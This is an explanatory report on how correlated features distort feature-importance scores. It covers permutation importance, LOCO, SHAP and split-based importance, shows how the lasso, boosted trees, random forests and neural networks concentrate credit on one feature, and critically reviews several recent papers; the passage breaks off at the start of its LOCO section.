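# Correlated features and single-feature dominance in feature-importance explanations

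## What does a feature-importance score measure, and why does correlation make it ambiguous?

A predictive model is a rule that estimates an unknown quantity, called the outcome, from known quantities, called features. Usually a computer works out the rule from past examples, a step called training. A feature-importance method describes how the model uses its features by giving each one a number. People tend to read these numbers as shares of the credit for the predictions.

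*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) opens with a bicycle-hire dataset of 731 daily records. The outcome is the number of bikes rented that day, and the twelve features include temperature, wind speed, season and day of the week. A global importance score is a single number for how much a feature, such as temperature, matters to the model's forecasts across all days. A local attribution splits one forecast, say for a particular Tuesday in July, into a part for the temperature, a part for the weekday and so on. But if rain puts off weekend riders more than commuters, a fixed rain effect plus a fixed weekend effect will not reproduce the forecast. The remainder is an interaction, the part of a model's output that cannot be written as a sum of separate effects.

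Temperature and season also overlap. Anyone who knows that it is July already knows something about how warm it is. Features that carry overlapping information are correlated, and the usual measure of the overlap is the linear correlation ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0 there is no straight-line relationship between two features, and at 1 each is an exact stand-in for the other. (Features can also overlap along a curve, which ρ may miss, and the word "correlated" covers that case too.)

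This report often refers to three methods. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases and records how much the model's error rises. LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out", retrains the model without the feature and records how much worse the new model does. Shapley values, usually called SHAP in machine learning, come from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

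These methods can give different results on the same data. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, which accounted for about 90% of the variation in bike rentals on days held back for testing. Permutation importance and LOCO both put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the top six features, but in different orders. Both calculations are correct, but they remove the information in temperature differently. Permutation importance shuffles temperature and tests the original forest on combinations such as warm January days, which were very rare in its training data. LOCO trains a new forest without temperature, which can recover part of the lost accuracy from the season and the month. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, similarly argue that refitting compares two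 models, so the result does not measure how much either of them relies on the feature.

### Two models with almost the same accuracy

A smaller example shows where the trouble starts. Take two features, X1 and X2, each following a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1 (the variance is the average squared distance from the average). They might be a pupil's marks in two similar exams, suitably rescaled. Their correlation is ρ = 0.9, and the outcome is

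Y = X1 + X2 + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with either feature. Model A is f = X1 + X2, which is exactly the predictable part of Y. Model B is f = 1.9·X1 and ignores X2 altogether. The 1.9 is no accident: the best guess at X2 from X1 alone is 0.9·X1, so the best guess at the sum is 1.9·X1.

How much accuracy does B give up? Start from A and move some weight δ from X2 to X1, so that the model becomes (1+δ)·X1 + (1−δ)·X2. It now misses the predictable part of Y by δ·(X1 − X2). The average of X1² is 1, so is the average of X2², and the average of X1·X2 is ρ. The average square of X1 − X2 is therefore 1 + 1 − 2ρ, and the extra squared error comes to

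2δ²(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.9, that is 0.2·δ². Moving all the weight to X1 (δ = 1) therefore adds 0.2 to the mean squared error, about 5% of the variance of the predictable part of Y, which is 2(1 + ρ) = 3.8. Model B adds slightly less, because its coefficient is the best one for predicting Y from X1 alone. It misses the predictable part of Y by X2 − 0.9·X1, whose average square is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

If both weights increase from 1 to 1+δ, the model's predictions are off by δ·(X1 + X2). The mean squared error is then 3.8·δ², nineteen times as large as when one weight increases by δ and the other decreases by δ.

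| Model | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the weight of X2 moved to X1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.9 | 0 | 0.19 |
| All the weight moved to X1 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Mirror image of B | 0 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| Both weights raised by half | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| Both weights doubled | 2 | 2 | 3.80 |

So the error forms a long valley with steep sides and a nearly flat floor. Accuracy determines the total weight on X1 and X2 fairly well but hardly constrains how that weight is divided, so credit can shift between them with almost no increase in error. The floor is nearly flat only because the features are correlated. If ρ were 0, moving all the weight to X1 would raise the error by 2, the whole predictable variance, and the model would do no better than always guessing the average.

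If the noise has variance 1, the two models have mean squared errors of 1.00 and 1.19, and A will have the lower error on a large enough test set. With only a hundred test cases, chance would shift the measured gap of 0.19 by roughly 0.09 in either direction, so the comparison would be less reliable. The gap also shrinks quickly as the correlation rises. At ρ = 0.99, the best model on X1 alone has an error only 0.02 higher.

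*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) considers the limiting case ρ = 1, where X2 is an exact copy of X1, and sets the outcome equal to their common value. One rule returns x2 and ignores x1. Another returns the average of x1 and x2, and so depends on both. The two rules give the same prediction on every case that can occur. They differ only at inputs such as x1 = 2, x2 = 0, which never occur, so more data from the same source would not distinguish them.

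### The set of good models

Breiman (2001) called this situation the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same events. His example was a search for the best regression on five variables out of thirty, which has about 140,000 candidates. He gave three possible equations with errors within 1% of one another, and only one variable appears in more than one of them.

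Fisher and colleagues formalized this idea as the Rashomon set, which contains every model in the class under study whose expected error is at most a chosen tolerance ε above that of a reference model. In the running example, with A as the reference, ε = 0.2, and all weighted sums of X1 and X2 as the class, the two weights must sum to between about 1.54 and 2.46, but the weight on X1 alone can be anything from just below 0 to just above 2. The set includes A, B, and B's mirror image 1.9·X2, which is exactly as accurate as B but puts the two features in the opposite order. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) builds a theorem about feature rankings on reversals of this kind.

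The size of the set depends on ε and on the class of models considered, both of which the analyst chooses. Most work has considered only one class at a time. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists methods that compute or approximate the set for decision trees, risk scores, additive models and one kind of neural network. An analyst can then report a range or distribution of importance instead of a single figure. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, searched across several classes at once and found that importance values can differ substantially between classes, even among models that predict about equally well.

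In practice, a feature can stand in for a correlated one, much as the arithmetic suggests. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) includes a test on artificial data in which only features 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 1000 truly mattered, and the models could use only a limited number of features. The most important features across the near-optimal models closely matched the true list. The main exception was that feature 599 replaced feature 600. The two had similar importance scores, which suggests that the models could use either one.

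### Model, data and cause

"How important is X1?" can mean at least three things, and models A and B help to pull them apart.

A feature-importance score can describe which inputs a particular rule uses. A and B describe the same data, but A uses both features equally, while B uses only X1 and would return the same predictions if someone filled the X2 column with random digits. A score of zero for X2 is therefore correct for B. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), though largely about spreading credit more evenly, acknowledges that if a model uses only one of two correlated features, an attribution that gives the other no credit is legitimate.

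The question can also be about what information X1 carries about Y in the data, in which case A and B are irrelevant. The answer still depends on whether X2 is already known. X1 alone accounts for 3.61 of the 3.8 units of predictable variance, but it adds only 0.19 to what X2 already provides. By symmetry, the same figures hold for X2. In their 2024 guide, Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor with several biomarkers, who may want to know which of them are associated with a disease, or whether measuring one of them is still necessary given the rest. They stress that no single score can answer more than one such question at a time. A feature can also be more informative in combination than alone. In a pure interaction, such as an outcome that is 1 when two fair coin tosses differ and 0 otherwise, neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but both together predict it perfectly.

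It can also be a question about causes: what would happen to Y if somebody changed X1? If the equation for Y describes a real mechanism, the answer depends on how the features are related. If X1 also drives X2, raising X1 by one unit raises X2 by 0.9 on average and Y by 1.9, while raising X2 by one unit raises Y by 1. If X2 drives X1, the two effects on Y swap. If some background factor drives both features, each has an effect of 1. But the equation may not describe a mechanism. With noise of variance 1, a hidden factor U could produce exactly the same data by feeding into X1 and X2 with weight 0.95 each and into Y with weight 2.0, plus independent noise in all three, in which case changing either feature would not affect Y.

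All four stories fit the same table of numbers, so neither A nor B can be used to choose between them. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) studies the same two-feature set-up, attributes the disputes over Shapley values to this missing causal information, and expects any method that uses only the model and the data to have some kind of problem. Even when the causal story is known, the information a feature adds to a prediction can differ from its causal effect. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, X determines an intermediate quantity M, and M determines Y. Once M is known, X adds nothing to the prediction of Y, but changing X still changes Y.

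Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it. In 42% of the papers, researchers treated the explanation of a model as a finding about the data. That inference is safe only if the model describes the data correctly and the explanation describes the model correctly. When features are correlated, good predictions do not guarantee the first condition, since B predicts nearly as well as A but does not show that X2 matters.

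### Where a dominant feature comes from

A dominant feature is the member of a correlated group that gets most of the group's credit in an explanation. A feature can become dominant in two ways.

Training may have produced a model that relies on feature A even though models that rely more on the features correlated with A would fit the data about equally well. Which of these models training produces can depend on properties of the training procedure that have little to do with accuracy. Some procedures tend to produce models that use few features, and some build on whichever feature they happened to pick early.

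The score also depends on the explanation method's rule for dividing credit among features. B's formula does not use X2, so a method that credits only the features in the formula gives X2 nothing. A method that also counts the information X2 carries about X1 gives X2 a share. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the first kind of rule suits someone who wants to know how a bank's model treated a loan application, and the second suits someone looking for genes worth testing further.

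Their gene experiment shows that both the training and the sharing rule can affect how correlated genes divide credit. They took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and defined an artificial drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. Then they trained a Lasso, a linear model with a penalty that drives many weights to exactly zero and tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. For the same model, marginal Shapley values, which follow the model's formula, recovered fewer of the 40 genes than conditional Shapley values, which let correlated genes share credit. Next they kept the marginal rule but replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, whose penalty lets correlated genes each keep some weight, so the model itself spread the credit. A biologist who sees only the final chart, with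 one gene at the top and its close correlates near zero, cannot tell whether the training or the sharing rule produced that pattern.

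## Why does a trained model come to rely on one of several correlated features?

Models A and B are almost equally accurate, so how training divides the weight between X1 and X2 depends on any penalty added to the error, the order in which the algorithm picks features, the random numbers it starts from, and chance patterns in the sample. The effects of these factors vary with the kind of model, and some kinds concentrate on one feature much more than other kinds do.

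### Lasso and elastic net

Ordinary linear regression on two features chooses the weights b1 and b2 that minimize squared error. The lasso adds a penalty proportional to |b1| + |b2|. Zou and Hastie (2005) observed in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that when the features in a group are very highly correlated, the lasso tends to keep one of them, and which one is arbitrary.

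The lasso penalty limits the sum |b1| + |b2|, which is 2 whether the weights are 1 and 1, 1.5 and 0.5, or 2 and 0, so the penalty itself does not favour using one feature. Zou and Hastie proved this for the extreme case of two identical features, where any same-sign division of their combined weight is an equally good lasso solution.

When the features are not quite identical, small accidents in the sample settle the matter. Rescale both features to have variance 1 in the sample, and write c1 and c2 for their covariances with the outcome (the average product, after subtracting the means). Let the lasso minimize half the mean squared error plus λ(|b1| + |b2|). As long as both weights are positive, the solution satisfies

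b1 + ρ·b2 = c1 − λ and ρ·b1 + b2 = c2 − λ.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

b1 − b2 = (c1 − c2)/(1 − ρ).

The penalty λ has cancelled out, so a heavier penalty doesn't change the gap between the two weights. It lowers both equally until the smaller one reaches zero and the model uses a single feature.

In the running example, c1 and c2 are both 1.9 with unlimited data. With 100 cases and noise of variance 1, they typically differ by about 0.045. If they come out as 1.92 and 1.88, the unpenalized weights differ by 0.04 / (1 − ρ) = 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.4, so they are 1.2 and 0.8. The lasso drops X2 only when λ reaches 1.52, and by then the total weight has fallen from 2 to 0.4. Few analysts would choose a penalty that severe, so at ρ = 0.9 the lasso will usually keep both features.

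When two features are nearly identical, their unpenalized weights can be far apart. The typical gap between the weights is √(2/(n(1 − ρ))) for n cases and correlation ρ. With n = 100, the gap is 0.45 at ρ = 0.9 but 4.5 at ρ = 0.999. Since the two weights sum to only about 2, a gap of 4.5 means that one is large and positive and the other is negative, and a tiny penalty is enough to set the negative weight to zero.

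Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, gave what they believe is the first proof that the lasso tends to pick one of two nearly identical features. In their setup, the outcome depends on a hidden quantity Z and an ordinary feature X3, and the data contain two noisy copies of Z, whose noise shrinks as the sample grows. As the penalty falls from a level that keeps every feature out of the model, with probability approaching 1 the first feature to enter is one of the copies and the second is X3. Each copy is equally likely to enter first. Once one copy is in the model, the other would add little, while X3 would still add its full contribution.

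The proof needs narrow conditions. Z must matter only slightly more than X3, because if Z were much stronger, the lasso could select both copies before X3. Faletto and Bien also note that the lasso can select every member of a correlated group if the penalty is light enough. But the pattern also occurs with less exact copies. They simulated 200 cases with ten proxies for Z, each correlated 0.9 with it, and ran the lasso on many random halves of the data. Each proxy was selected less often than many features with weaker effects, although any one of the proxies would have been better for prediction.

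Caraker and colleagues make a much stronger claim. They state that the lasso selects exactly one feature from each correlated group, so that the ratio of the top feature's credit to any other's is infinite at any ρ above 0. This is wrong when weakly correlated features both carry signal. Take Y = X1 + X2 + noise with ρ = 0.1. With unlimited data both covariances are 1.1, and the lasso gives each feature a weight of 1 − λ/1.1, so the ratio is 1 for every penalty that leaves anything in the model. With 100 cases the typical gap is 0.15, which means weights of roughly 1.07 and 0.93 before the penalty. The claim is a fair approximation for near-copies or very heavy penalties. (Their theorem about rankings does not depend on it.)

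Zou and Hastie's elastic net adds a second penalty, proportional to b1² + b2². This one does depend on the split: it is 2 for weights of 1 and 1, and 4 for weights of 2 and 0. If λ₂ is its strength, scaled so that the added term is λ₂/2 times the sum of squares, the gap becomes

b1 − b2 = (c1 − c2)/(1 − ρ + λ₂).

With λ₂ = 0.1, the gap in the example halves from 0.4 to 0.2, while the total weight falls by only 5%. A small squared penalty can therefore even out the weights with little loss of fit, because moving weight from one feature to the other hardly changes the error. Zou and Hastie proved more generally that, for two features with weights of the same sign, the gap, measured relative to the size of the outcome, is at most √(2(1 − ρ)) divided by the strength of the squared penalty. The gap shrinks to zero as the features become copies of each other.

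After a rescaling that undoes some of the shrinkage, the elastic net is equivalent to a lasso that treats every correlation as smaller than it is. *Characterizing L2Boosting* (2012) attributes much of the elastic net's success to this "decorrelation" and applies the idea to boosting. However, the squared penalty pulls the weights of correlated features together even when their true effects differ. *Random lasso* (2011) gives an example about eggs and health in which two highly correlated variables have opposite effects. An elastic net's even split of weight between correlated features is therefore partly due to the penalty, much as a lasso's uneven split is partly due to chance.

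### Boosted trees

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, called splits, such as whether X1 is above 0, and makes one prediction for each final group. Gradient boosting builds many trees in sequence. It fits each new tree to the residuals, which are the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds only a fraction of the new tree's prediction to the model. That fraction is the learning rate.

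*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* proposes that fitting trees in sequence favours whichever correlated feature the algorithm happens to split on first. Suppose the first tree splits on X1. This removes some of X1's signal from the residuals, and some of X2's as well, because the two overlap. On this account, X1 still has a slight advantage in the next round, is chosen for more of the later splits, and gradually builds up a large lead. The paper calls this growing advantage first-mover bias.

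The simplest version of the calculation points the other way. Replace each tree with a straight line on one feature and use a learning rate of 0.1. In the running example X1 and X2 start level, each with covariance 1.9 with the outcome. If X1 goes first, the model becomes 0.19·X1 and the residual is 0.81·X1 + X2 + noise. The covariance of the residual with X1 is now 0.81 + 0.9 = 1.71, and with X2 it is 0.729 + 1 = 1.729. X2 wins the second round. In general, if the weights so far are w1 and w2, the covariance for X1 exceeds the one for X2 by

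(1 − ρ)(w2 − w1),

so the feature with less weight is always the better choice next. One-split trees behave the same way here. After a first split on X1 at 0, the best next split on X2 reduces the squared error by about 5% more than the best next split on X1.

The paper's worked example gives the opposite result because its outcome is y = A + noise, so the correlated feature B has no effect of its own. After one round on A, the gain from using A again is 1/ρ² times the gain from B, or 1.23 times at ρ = 0.9. The ratio was the same before the first round, so A's advantage comes entirely from being the better predictor. The appendix acknowledges that when both features matter equally, linear boosting alternates between them and no concentration builds up. It attributes the concentration seen in real boosted trees to threshold splits, trees with several levels, and the common practice of offering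 each tree only a random subset of the features, but it reports no experiment that isolates any of these factors.

Still, the force that restores an even split is weak. It is proportional to 1 − ρ, and in the example it is 0.019 out of about 1.7, or 1%. A little sampling noise, or a few rounds in which X2 is unavailable, can easily outweigh it. Correlation may therefore produce lopsided models because little corrects an imbalance, even if being chosen first gives a feature no advantage.

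The experiments used XGBoost, a popular boosting program. One test measured how much of the credit for a group of five equally important features with correlation ρ = 0.9 went to the top one. An even split would give 0.2. In a single model, the top feature's share rose steadily with the number of trees, as the first-mover account predicts. The share stayed flat when the researchers divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the explanations. This is weaker evidence for the account, because averaging would cancel lopsided credit whatever its cause, as long as the top feature differed between models.

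The main experiment used 5,000 cases and 50 features in ten groups of five. The researchers compared a tuned model, the best of 30 candidates, with a single model of about 15,000 trees. They repeated everything 50 times on fresh data and measured stability as the average rank correlation between the SHAP rankings, where 1 means identical rankings.

| ρ within groups | Stability, tuned model | Stability, large model | Difference | Prediction error, tuned | Prediction error, large |
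|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.017 | 0.611 | 0.772 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.007 | 0.620 | 0.768 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.009 | 0.619 | 0.758 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.020 | 0.613 | 0.733 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.025 | 0.610 | 0.728 |

At ρ = 0.9 the large model is less stable, 0.938 against 0.958. The paper treats this as strong evidence that sequential training is the cause. But the large model is already 0.017 behind when the features are uncorrelated, and a first-mover effect among correlated features cannot explain that gap. It also predicts worse at every level of correlation, with errors about 20% larger at ρ = 0.9. A poorly fitted model could give less stable rankings for many reasons, so the comparison is partly confounded. Two of the paper's other baselines add to the doubt, because both come closer to 0.958 at ρ = 0.9. Tuning the large model's depth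 and learning rate raised its stability to 0.948, and a single model with 2,000 trees scored 0.956.

The trend from ρ = 0.5 upwards is better evidence. Both models become less stable as the correlation rises, and the large one loses stability faster. Credit within groups also becomes less even. The standard deviation of the scores in a group, as a fraction of their average, rose from 0.163 at ρ = 0 to 0.232 at ρ = 0.9 for the tuned model, and from 0.170 to 0.258 for the large one. So boosted trees concentrate credit more when features are correlated, and very long sequences seem to strengthen this effect. It is unclear how much of this comes from a feature's early lead reinforcing itself.

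The choice is also not arbitrary when one feature is a better predictor. In a further test, only one of two features affected the outcome, and the other was merely correlated with it (ρ = 0.9). In the tuned model, the feature that affected the outcome had about 93% of the importance and ranked first in all 50 runs.

### How large is the imbalance?

Caraker and colleagues turned the first-mover idea into a formula. Suppose a boosted model makes T splits on two correlated features, and X1 goes first. The part of X2 that X1 does not predict is X2 − ρ·X1, which has variance 1 − ρ². They assume that the algorithm then divides its splits between X1 and X2 in the proportion 1 to 1 − ρ². X1 gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and X2 gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). If credit is proportional to the number of splits, the ratio of X1's credit to X2's is

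1/(1 − ρ²).

At ρ = 0.9 the ratio is 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26, which would give X1 about 84% of the credit. As ρ approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit.

They checked the result with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. But the proof assumes the split counts, so the check confirms only that the ratio follows from them, not that real trees behave this way. There is reason to doubt that they do, because the argument discounts X2 for its overlap with X1 but does not discount X1, although earlier trees have already used up part of its signal. The two counts also add up to T only for a pair of features. In a group of five at ρ = 0.9, they add up to 1.48·T, which is impossible if each of the T trees makes one split.

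Their own measurements differ widely from the prediction. They trained XGBoost models of 100 trees on groups of five equally correlated features, with 30 random seeds per setting, and compared how often the models split on each feature in a group. A tree's depth is the largest number of splits that any one case passes through.

| Tree depth | Ratio at ρ = 0.3 | Ratio at ρ = 0.7 | Ratio at ρ = 0.9 | Ratio at ρ = 0.95 |
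|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Predicted, 1/(1 − ρ²) | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |

At ρ = 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio two to four times as large as the measured ones. At ρ = 0.3, it predicts too small a ratio, especially for the deepest trees, whose measured ratio is already 2.23 and rises only to 2.49 at ρ = 0.9. Most of the imbalance in these trees therefore depends little on how strongly the features are correlated. The test is imperfect because these models used a learning rate of 1.0, while the derivation assumes a small one.

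Caraker and colleagues propose a correction, 1/(1 − αρ²), where α is the fraction of a feature's signal that a tree captures. For one-split trees, α should in theory be near 2/π, or 0.64, because a single split at the middle can capture that share of a bell curve's variance. The best-fitting value was 0.60, which gives a ratio of 1.95 at ρ = 0.9, close to the measured 1.99. But with α = 0.60 the ratio can never exceed 2.5, however closely the features are correlated, whereas the uncorrected formula lets it grow without limit. At depth 3 the fitted α is 0.30, which has no comparable derivation, and at depth 10 the formula does not fit well at all. They describe their quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions, which is generous at high correlations, where the uncorrected formula can be off by a factor of eight.

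### Random forests

In a random forest, by contrast, each tree learns separately from its own random resample of the data. No tree fits another's residuals, so an early choice cannot influence later trees. If two features are equally good and each of 100 trees picks one at random, the split will typically be about 55 to 45. With 10,000 trees it will typically be about 5,050 to 4,950. Caraker and colleagues argue informally on this basis that the credit ratio in a forest approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

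Separate training only partly explains why a forest spreads its use across correlated features. The trees draw their resamples from one dataset, so if X1 happens to look slightly better than X2 in that dataset, most trees will tend to prefer it, and adding trees will not change this. A forest also usually considers only a random subset of the features at each split, which spreads the use further. Suppose each feature has a one-in-three chance of being available at a split, independently of the others. Among the splits where at least one of the pair is available, X1 is alone 40% of the time, X2 is alone 40% of the time, and both are available 20% of the time. Even if X1 is always chosen over X2 when both are available, it gets only 60% of the choices, compared with 100% if every feature were always available.

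The same arithmetic applies when X2 is correlated with X1 but has no effect of its own. The forest will still use X2 whenever X1 is missing from the draw, so spreading the credit can also give some to a feature that has no effect.

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* used forests to check its account. At ρ = 0.9, the forest's stability was 0.978, compared with 0.958 for the tuned boosted model. However, the forest's prediction error was also higher, at 0.957 compared with 0.613, so the two models differed in much more than whether their trees learned in sequence. The forest's runs also agreed less on the top five features, with agreement of 0.375 compared with about 0.55 for the tuned model. Someone who reads only the top few bars of a chart may therefore see less consistency from the forest, despite its higher overall stability.

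### Neural networks

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This process can leave correlated features with unequal weights, even in a linear model. In the running example, the error in the total weight b1 + b2 shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 + ρ = 1.9, while the gap b1 − b2 shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 − ρ = 0.1, which is 19 times slower. If the weights start at 0.2 and −0.2, then by the time the total is 99% of the way to its target, 78% of the initial gap remains, and the weights are about 1.15 and 0.83. Much longer training would even them out but barely improve the predictions, so there is little reason to continue.

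A feature's units also affect how much the model relies on it. If a change of units doubles X1's values, its contribution to the predictions initially grows four times as fast as X2's. If the weights start at zero, then by the time the model has learned nearly all of the combined contribution, X1 and X2 have the equivalent of weights of about 1.5 and 0.5 on the original scale. Gradient descent thus favours features that it learns quickly, even when others are just as informative.

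In classification, where a model assigns cases to categories, learning a frequent feature can slow down the learning of a rarer one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect, and analyzed it where one feature is present in every example of a class and another in only some. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, gives the most influence to cases that the network still gets wrong. Once the network can classify most cases from the frequent feature, those cases contribute little to further changes in the weights, which leaves too little signal to learn the rarer feature.

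*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with a network of 500 hidden units and points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. After the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could narrowly separate the classes, the network relied on the horizontal position alone, even though its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, several standard methods for reducing overfitting and a different optimizer did not change this. The network learned a curved boundary that used both positions only after the usual penalty on large weights was replaced with a penalty on large outputs, which limits how confident the network can become from the first feature. This supports the proposed mechanism, because the new penalty directly targets the loss of signal.

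The paper also proves that, when the learning of two features is linked, increasing the strength of the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof covers two-class problems and very wide networks that behave almost linearly during training. Its "features" are patterns in how the network responds across cases and need not match columns in a table, so the proof applies to correlated inputs such as X1 and X2 only by analogy. Simplicity bias is the broader term for networks' tendency to settle on simple patterns when more complex ones would also predict the outcome. A feature with a straight-line relationship to the outcome can therefore dominate a correlated feature with a curved one, even if both carry the same information.

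In 2026 Caraker and colleagues measured how much feature importance varies between training runs by training 20 small neural networks on a breast-cancer dataset with many near-duplicate measurements of tumour size. For 87% of feature pairs, the order of importance differed between runs often enough to count as unstable, compared with 37% for XGBoost. When they kept one network fixed and re-estimated only its Shapley values, which relies on random sampling, just 11% of pairs were unstable, so most of the variation came from training. The experiment did not test whether starvation, the random starting weights or something else caused it. Caraker and colleagues therefore give no fixed credit ratio for neural networks, and say only that it depends on the architecture and the initial weights.

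## What do global importance scores show when features are correlated?

If X1 and X2 were uncorrelated, the common global scores would agree about Y = X1 + X2 + noise. Split-based importance, which credits a feature for the splits a tree makes on it, would give each feature 1. LOCO would also give each feature 1, and permutation importance would give each 2, for reasons of arithmetic explained below. At ρ = 0.9, the split-based score rises to about 1.9 in a typical forest, permutation importance for model A stays at 2, and LOCO falls to 0.19. The equation for Y hasn't changed, so the gaps come from how each method handles the information that the two features share. (Another popular score averages the size of a feature's SHAP values over all cases, and so depends on how SHAP divides each single prediction.)

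### Split-based importance

Each split in a regression tree reduces the variance of the outcome within groups, and split-based importance adds up these reductions. Its usual name is mean decrease in impurity, or MDI, and for feature j in one tree it is

MDI(j) = sum, over all splits on j, of (share of cases reaching the split) × (fall in the variance of the outcome).

A forest's score is the average over its trees. Classification trees replace the variance with another measure of how mixed a group is, often the Gini index.

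In *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, Scornet (2020) proved that the MDI scores of all features add up to the variance that the tree explains. In the running example, this sum is 3.8 for a tree that captures the predictable part of Y and none of the noise. For a given sum, one feature can gain credit only if others lose it. If the tree keeps growing until every final group holds a single case, the sum rises to the whole variance of Y, which is 4.8 when the noise has variance 1. More than a fifth of that sum comes from fitting noise, and Scornet advises against computing MDI from fully grown trees.

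In a single tree, the first split on correlated features accounts for a large share of the total importance. Suppose the tree splits on X1 at 0. The average outcome is 1.52 on one side and −1.52 on the other, so the split reduces the variance by 1.52², or 2.30. That gives X1 60% of the 3.8, so it will have a higher importance than X2 whatever the later splits are. In general, the first split's share is (1 + ρ)/π, which is only 32% for uncorrelated features. X1 and X2 are equally good candidates for that split, so which one the tree uses depends on small chance differences in the sample. If the features are exact copies, the choice depends instead on the software's tie-breaking rule or its random numbers, as an example in *Null importance* shows.

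A forest averages over trees that split first on different features. If X1 and X2 come first equally often, each gets 1.9, almost twice what an uncorrelated feature would get. Scornet shows that when two groups of features are independent and do not interact, the scores within each group add up to that group's own contribution to the variance. If the equation also included a feature X3, with coefficient 1 and no correlation with the others, X3 would therefore get 1, while X1 and X2 would share 3.8, of which 1.8 exists only because they are positively correlated. Someone reading the chart would conclude that X1 matters nearly twice as much as X3, although a one-unit change in either has the same effect on the equation. With ρ = −0.9, X1 and X2 would mostly cancel out and get 0.1 each.

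Averaging over trees doesn't always share the credit evenly because, as *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) explains, randomization weakens but does not remove the tendency of one feature to mask another. Features with no effect on the outcome can also get the highest scores. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025), which proposes reweighting the cases as a remedy, compared three artificial datasets over 1,000 runs each. The features that drove the outcome had the highest MDI when all features were independent or equally correlated, but features with no effect had the highest MDI when the correlations were uneven.

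The feature that a tree splits on first can end up with the lower importance score. Suppose household savings equal 1.1·income − spending, with income and spending each coded as +1 for above average and −1 for below. Half of households are above average on each, and the two codes match in 75% of households, so ρ = 0.5. High earners also tend to spend more, which hides much of each feature's effect when the tree splits on that feature alone. A first split on income reduces the variance by (1.1 − 0.5)² = 0.36, and one on spending by only (1 − 0.55)² = 0.20, so the tree splits on income first. Within each income group, differences in spending still give savings a variance of 0.75, which the next splits remove. Spending therefore scores 0.75 and income 0.36, less than a third of the total, even though income has the slightly larger coefficient.

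### Permutation importance

For squared error, permutation importance is

PI(j) = (mean squared error with feature j shuffled) − (mean squared error with the real data).

If the model is a weighted sum, shuffling replaces a case's X1 with the value X1′ from a random other case, and the prediction changes by b·(X1′ − X1), where b is the weight on X1. X1 and X1′ are unrelated and each has variance 1, so the average square of the change is 2b². The model's original errors are uncorrelated with X1 in both A and B, so the whole 2b² appears as extra error:

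PI(j) = 2b².

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, proved more generally that if the true relationship is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, and the model has learned it exactly, each feature's importance score is twice the variance of its term.

Model A has weights of 1 and 1, so its scores are 2 and 2. Model B has weights of 1.9 and 0, so its scores are 7.22 and 0. Swapping B's weights gives a model with the same accuracy and scores of 0 and 7.22. The correlation ρ doesn't appear in the formula and matters only because it means training can produce such different weights with almost no loss of accuracy.

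A's scores would therefore still be 2 and 2 at ρ = 0.999, when either feature could replace the other almost perfectly. These scores correctly describe model A, which uses both features. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) treats a high score for a nearly redundant feature as a failure of reliability, but it is a failure only if the score is supposed to measure what the feature adds to the others.

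Permutation scores also can't be read as shares of the predictable variance. That variance is 3.8 in both cases, but A's scores add up to 4 and B's to 7.22. Shuffling X1 raises B's error from 1.19 to 8.41, far above the 4.8 from always guessing the average. B still gives X1 its full weight although the values are now wrong, and this increases the error more than having no X1 values would.

### LOCO

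As a formula, the LOCO score is

LOCO(j) = (error of the model trained without j) − (error of the model trained with all features).

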